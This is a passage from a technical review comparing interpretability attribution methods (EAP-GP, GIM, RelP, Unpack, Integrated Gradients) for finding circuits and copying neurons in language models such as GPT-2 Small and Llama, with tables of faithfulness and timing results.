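$$\gamma_{j+1} = \gamma_j - \frac{g_j}{\lVert g_j \rVert}, \qquad g_j = \nabla_{\gamma_j} \lVert G(\gamma_j) - G(x') \rVert^2$$

It then averages the gradients along this path and multiplies the average by the total change in the activation. The table compares circuits in GPT-2 Small at 97.5% sparsity, meaning they leave out that share of the model's connections. EAP is ordinary attribution patching applied to connections. In the name task, the model must complete "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice". In the year task, it must give a plausible end date.

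| Method | Name task: faithfulness | Name task: time | Year task: faithfulness | Year task: time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EAP | 56.9% | 13 s | 96.3% | 12 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 50 s | 97.6% | 44 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 233 s | 99.8% | 211 s |

The gain on the name task is large, but EAP-GP took almost five times as long as EAP-IG when both used five steps. EAP-IG could have used many more steps in that time.

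It is also unclear why a curved path should be better. The output doesn't change in a flat region, so the region isn't an error in itself. When only one activation changes, exact integration gives the same total along any path between the same two points. A different path can help when there are too few steps, but so can adding steps or placing them better.

The printed formula also multiplies the average gradient by the total change instead of multiplying each step's gradient by the change at that step, so on a curved path the result need not equal the change in output. Zhang and colleagues found that using more than five steps sometimes lowered faithfulness, which one wouldn't expect if extra steps only made the calculation more exact. They suggest that the gradients become unstable near the end of the path.

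### Giving credit to redundant attention

GIM, a method by Edin and colleagues, changes the backward pass to correct for self-repair inside attention. The forward pass is unchanged, but the gradient calculation uses a softmax with a temperature of 2, which spreads the attention more evenly.

Suppose three positions have attention scores of 4, 4 and 0, and the first two carry the same label. The normal weights are about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009. At a temperature of 2 they become 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063. If the label contributes 1 to the output and the third position contributes nothing, putting the new weights into the gradient formula raises the first position's gradient from 0.0045 to 0.030.

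GIM also treats the divisor in layer normalisation as a constant and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. It makes all its changes during backpropagation, so it doesn't need the repeated passes of Integrated Gradients.

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. On a fact-checking dataset, ranking Llama 3.1 8B's input tokens with GIM gave a comprehensiveness of 0.69, compared with 0.50 for Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients did better on Gemma 2 2B, with 0.47 against GIM's 0.42.

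GIM did much better than Integrated Gradients on internal components in the early layers of Llama 3.2 1B, but slightly worse in the middle and late layers. The early advantage could matter for copying neurons, since pruning worked best in layer 0 for half of the models for which Ali and colleagues report a layer. Edin and colleagues acknowledge they can't show that correcting for self-repair causes GIM's improvement, because changing the temperature also affects the gradients in other ways.

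They justify the extra credit by comparing redundant components to two soldiers who fire at the same prisoner. Either shot alone would have killed him, so removing one changes nothing, but both soldiers are responsible. Crediting both components is a sensible way to explain what the model did. It also suits pruning if the researcher removes both, but removing only one would leave the copying intact.

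### Freezing the nonlinearities

RelP goes further and makes the whole backward pass linear. Arora and colleagues' version treats attention weights, normalisation divisors and the nonlinear part of each neuron's activation function as constants. A neuron's score is the change in its activation multiplied by its gradient in this simplified model. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for their version of Integrated Gradients.

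They compared RelP and Integrated Gradients on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, choosing neurons from 300 pairs of prompts per task and testing them on 40 more. RelP needed about 200 neurons, less than 0.05% of the model's MLP neurons, for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. Integrated Gradients needed more neurons for comparable results.

RelP also did better when the researchers had no second prompt and used a zero baseline. This part of the comparison is closest to the search for copying neurons, which also uses a zero baseline.

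Circuits made from an MLP's neuron activations were also about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the numbers in its output vector. Arora and colleagues suggest that activations work better because the nonlinear function applies to each one separately, before the output matrix mixes them. The smaller circuits support Ali and colleagues' decision to score individual hidden units when searching for copying neurons.

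But RelP would miss some plausible copying neurons. A neuron might make an induction head attend more strongly to the "2" without changing what the head reads there. RelP freezes the attention weights, so it doesn't count that effect. If copying neurons in layer 0 act by changing where later heads attend, RelP could rank them lower than Integrated Gradients does, despite RelP's better results on verbs. GIM, by contrast, strengthens some of the gradients that RelP removes.

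A more useful consequence of freezing the normalisation divisor is that RelP and GIM would give low scores to entropy neurons, which act mainly through that divisor. Integrated Gradients can give them sizeable scores.

### Following credit without gradients

In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) propose an attribution method called Unpack that uses no gradients. It starts with each component's direct contribution to a logit. It divides an attention head's contribution among the positions the head reads from, and an MLP's contribution among its neurons. It then traces these contributions back to the earlier components that produced the values and determined how strongly the model selected them.

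Unpack splits the credit at each attention head equally among the query, key and value. Unlike RelP, it can therefore credit a neuron that influences where a head attends. It needs one forward pass, but tracing individual routes takes a lot of computation in deep models.

Unpack is the only one of these methods that has been tested directly on the inputs of induction heads. Wang and colleagues had earlier used patching to find a 26-head circuit for the name task in GPT-2 Small, including previous-token heads that supply the induction heads' keys. Chen and colleagues then used Unpack to trace the keys of four induction heads on 100 prompts. In the resulting rankings, which exclude layer 0, previous-token heads appeared in 98% of cases, with a median rank of 3, and other induction heads appeared in only 3%.

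They also tried to separate copying from suppression. In the name task, the second "Bob" could make the model more likely to answer "Bob" by being copied, but it also triggers heads that suppress repeated names. To measure copying alone, they used control prompts with three different names and calculated the third name's credit for predicting itself. Its credit for predicting one of the other names measured the effect of position. From these they calculated how much of the copying had disappeared:

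$$E = \frac{\text{copying} - \text{repeated name}}{\text{copying} - \text{position}} = \frac{23.9 - 7.3}{23.9 - 8.7} = 1.09$$

The numbers are percentages of the total positive credit. A score of 0 would mean that copying was fully preserved, and a score of 1 would mean that suppression cancelled it. Two gradient-based methods gave 0.89 and 0.67. Nobody knows the correct value, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that a higher score makes Unpack better.

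A similar comparison for the vowel prompt would measure how much credit the label "2" gets for the answer "2" and how much it gets for a digit that isn't in the prompt. The difference would separate copying from a general preference for digits.

The control prompts also exposed a weakness in scores that measure contribution, which gave components in layer 0 high credit whether or not the task was present. When no name was repeated, components of the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the relevant inputs 30 to 70 percentage points less often, but components in layer 0 appeared about as often as before.

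This is a reason to re-examine the copying neurons in layer 0. Ali and colleagues chose the layer by accuracy, so high scores alone can't explain why layer 0 came first. But the search could have ranked neurons within that layer highly because they are active on every prompt. Comparing these neurons' scores on copying prompts with their scores on matched prompts that don't lead the model to copy would show whether they respond specifically to copying.

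### When the search can correct a poor target

The 2025 follow-up by Ali and colleagues used a much less specific target, the model's highest logit, and improved accuracy on multiple-choice tests. For copying neurons, a similar target based on the highest probability produced less than half the full method's average gain.

The most likely explanation is that the choice of neurons depends mostly on accuracy. The scores are used only to identify candidates, and the search then tries removing 5 to 40% of them from each layer in turn. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that high-scoring neurons are essential in some layers. The search rejects those layers because pruning them lowers accuracy, so the target needs to yield a useful set of neurons to prune in only one layer.

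The follow-up also selects neurons separately for each dataset. When neurons are instead selected on vowel counting and pruning them has to help with plurals and capitals too, it matters more that the target singles out copying. Removing neurons that favour a particular digit could improve vowel counting without helping on the other two tasks.

Using logits may also help, because a logit can still change a lot when the probability is close to its limit. Nobody has tested these explanations by swapping the targets between the two studies.

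The follow-up's choice of layer is also uncertain because the paper describes using the same ten examples to score the neurons and to choose what to prune, although it elsewhere mentions a separate validation set. With ten examples, accuracy can take only 11 values, but a 32-layer model has 256 combinations of layer and pruning rate, so many of the combinations must have the same accuracy. Using 20 examples instead of ten lowered accuracy on a yes-or-no reading test from 78.1% to 76.2%, which also suggests that the selection is noisy.

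### A better circuit may not mean better pruning

A circuit for copying can include components that the model needs for other work. In this invented example, one neuron helps heads find labels in the prompt, and another favours the retrieved label over the model's own count:

| Neuron removed | Lead of the copied label, in logits | Accuracy at looking up facts in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 | 90% |
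| Helps find labels | −1 | 40% |
| Favours the retrieved label | −0.5 | 90% |

The neuron that helps find labels has the larger effect on copying, so an accurate attribution method should rank it first, and a faithful circuit should include it. But it is the worse neuron to prune, because removing it also damages the model's ability to use its prompt. With a more accurate attribution method, researchers would prune it more consistently unless they also measured performance on other tasks.

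Faithfulness tests disable everything outside a small circuit, while pruning removes a few neurons and keeps the rest. Completeness and comprehensiveness tests are closer to pruning because they remove the selected components, but they still measure only the behaviour used to select those components.

A method's advantage can also depend on the measure used. EAP-GP was well ahead on faithfulness in the name task, but it did about as well as the older methods when Zhang and colleagues compared its circuit with the one Wang and colleagues had found by hand. A high score for individual neurons also doesn't guarantee a visible effect. Arora and colleagues used RelP to find neurons involved in naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas, then strengthened or weakened six groups of them. Changing five of the groups could change the model's top answer, but changing the group associated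 with the concept of a state could not.

The table lists the main tests of each method and how closely they approach induction:

| Method | Main tests | Induction heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AtP\* | effects of components on selected prompt pairs | no separate test |
| Second-order correction | patching effects, name and year tasks | only as part of the name circuit |
| EAP-GP | name, year, verb and three other tasks | only as part of the name circuit |
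| GIM | classification and question answering | no separate test |
| RelP | verb agreement, state capitals | no separate test |
| Unpack | name and year tasks, ordinary text | yes, by tracing their inputs |
| Integrated Gradients on the highest logit | multiple-choice questions | no separate test |

None of these studies reports using its method to find copying neurons. A direct comparison would change only how the neurons are scored, keeping the same vowel prompts, signed target, and search over layers and pruning rates. It would then count copying errors on other tasks and measure accuracy on tasks that require copying. Randomly chosen neurons should go through the same search.
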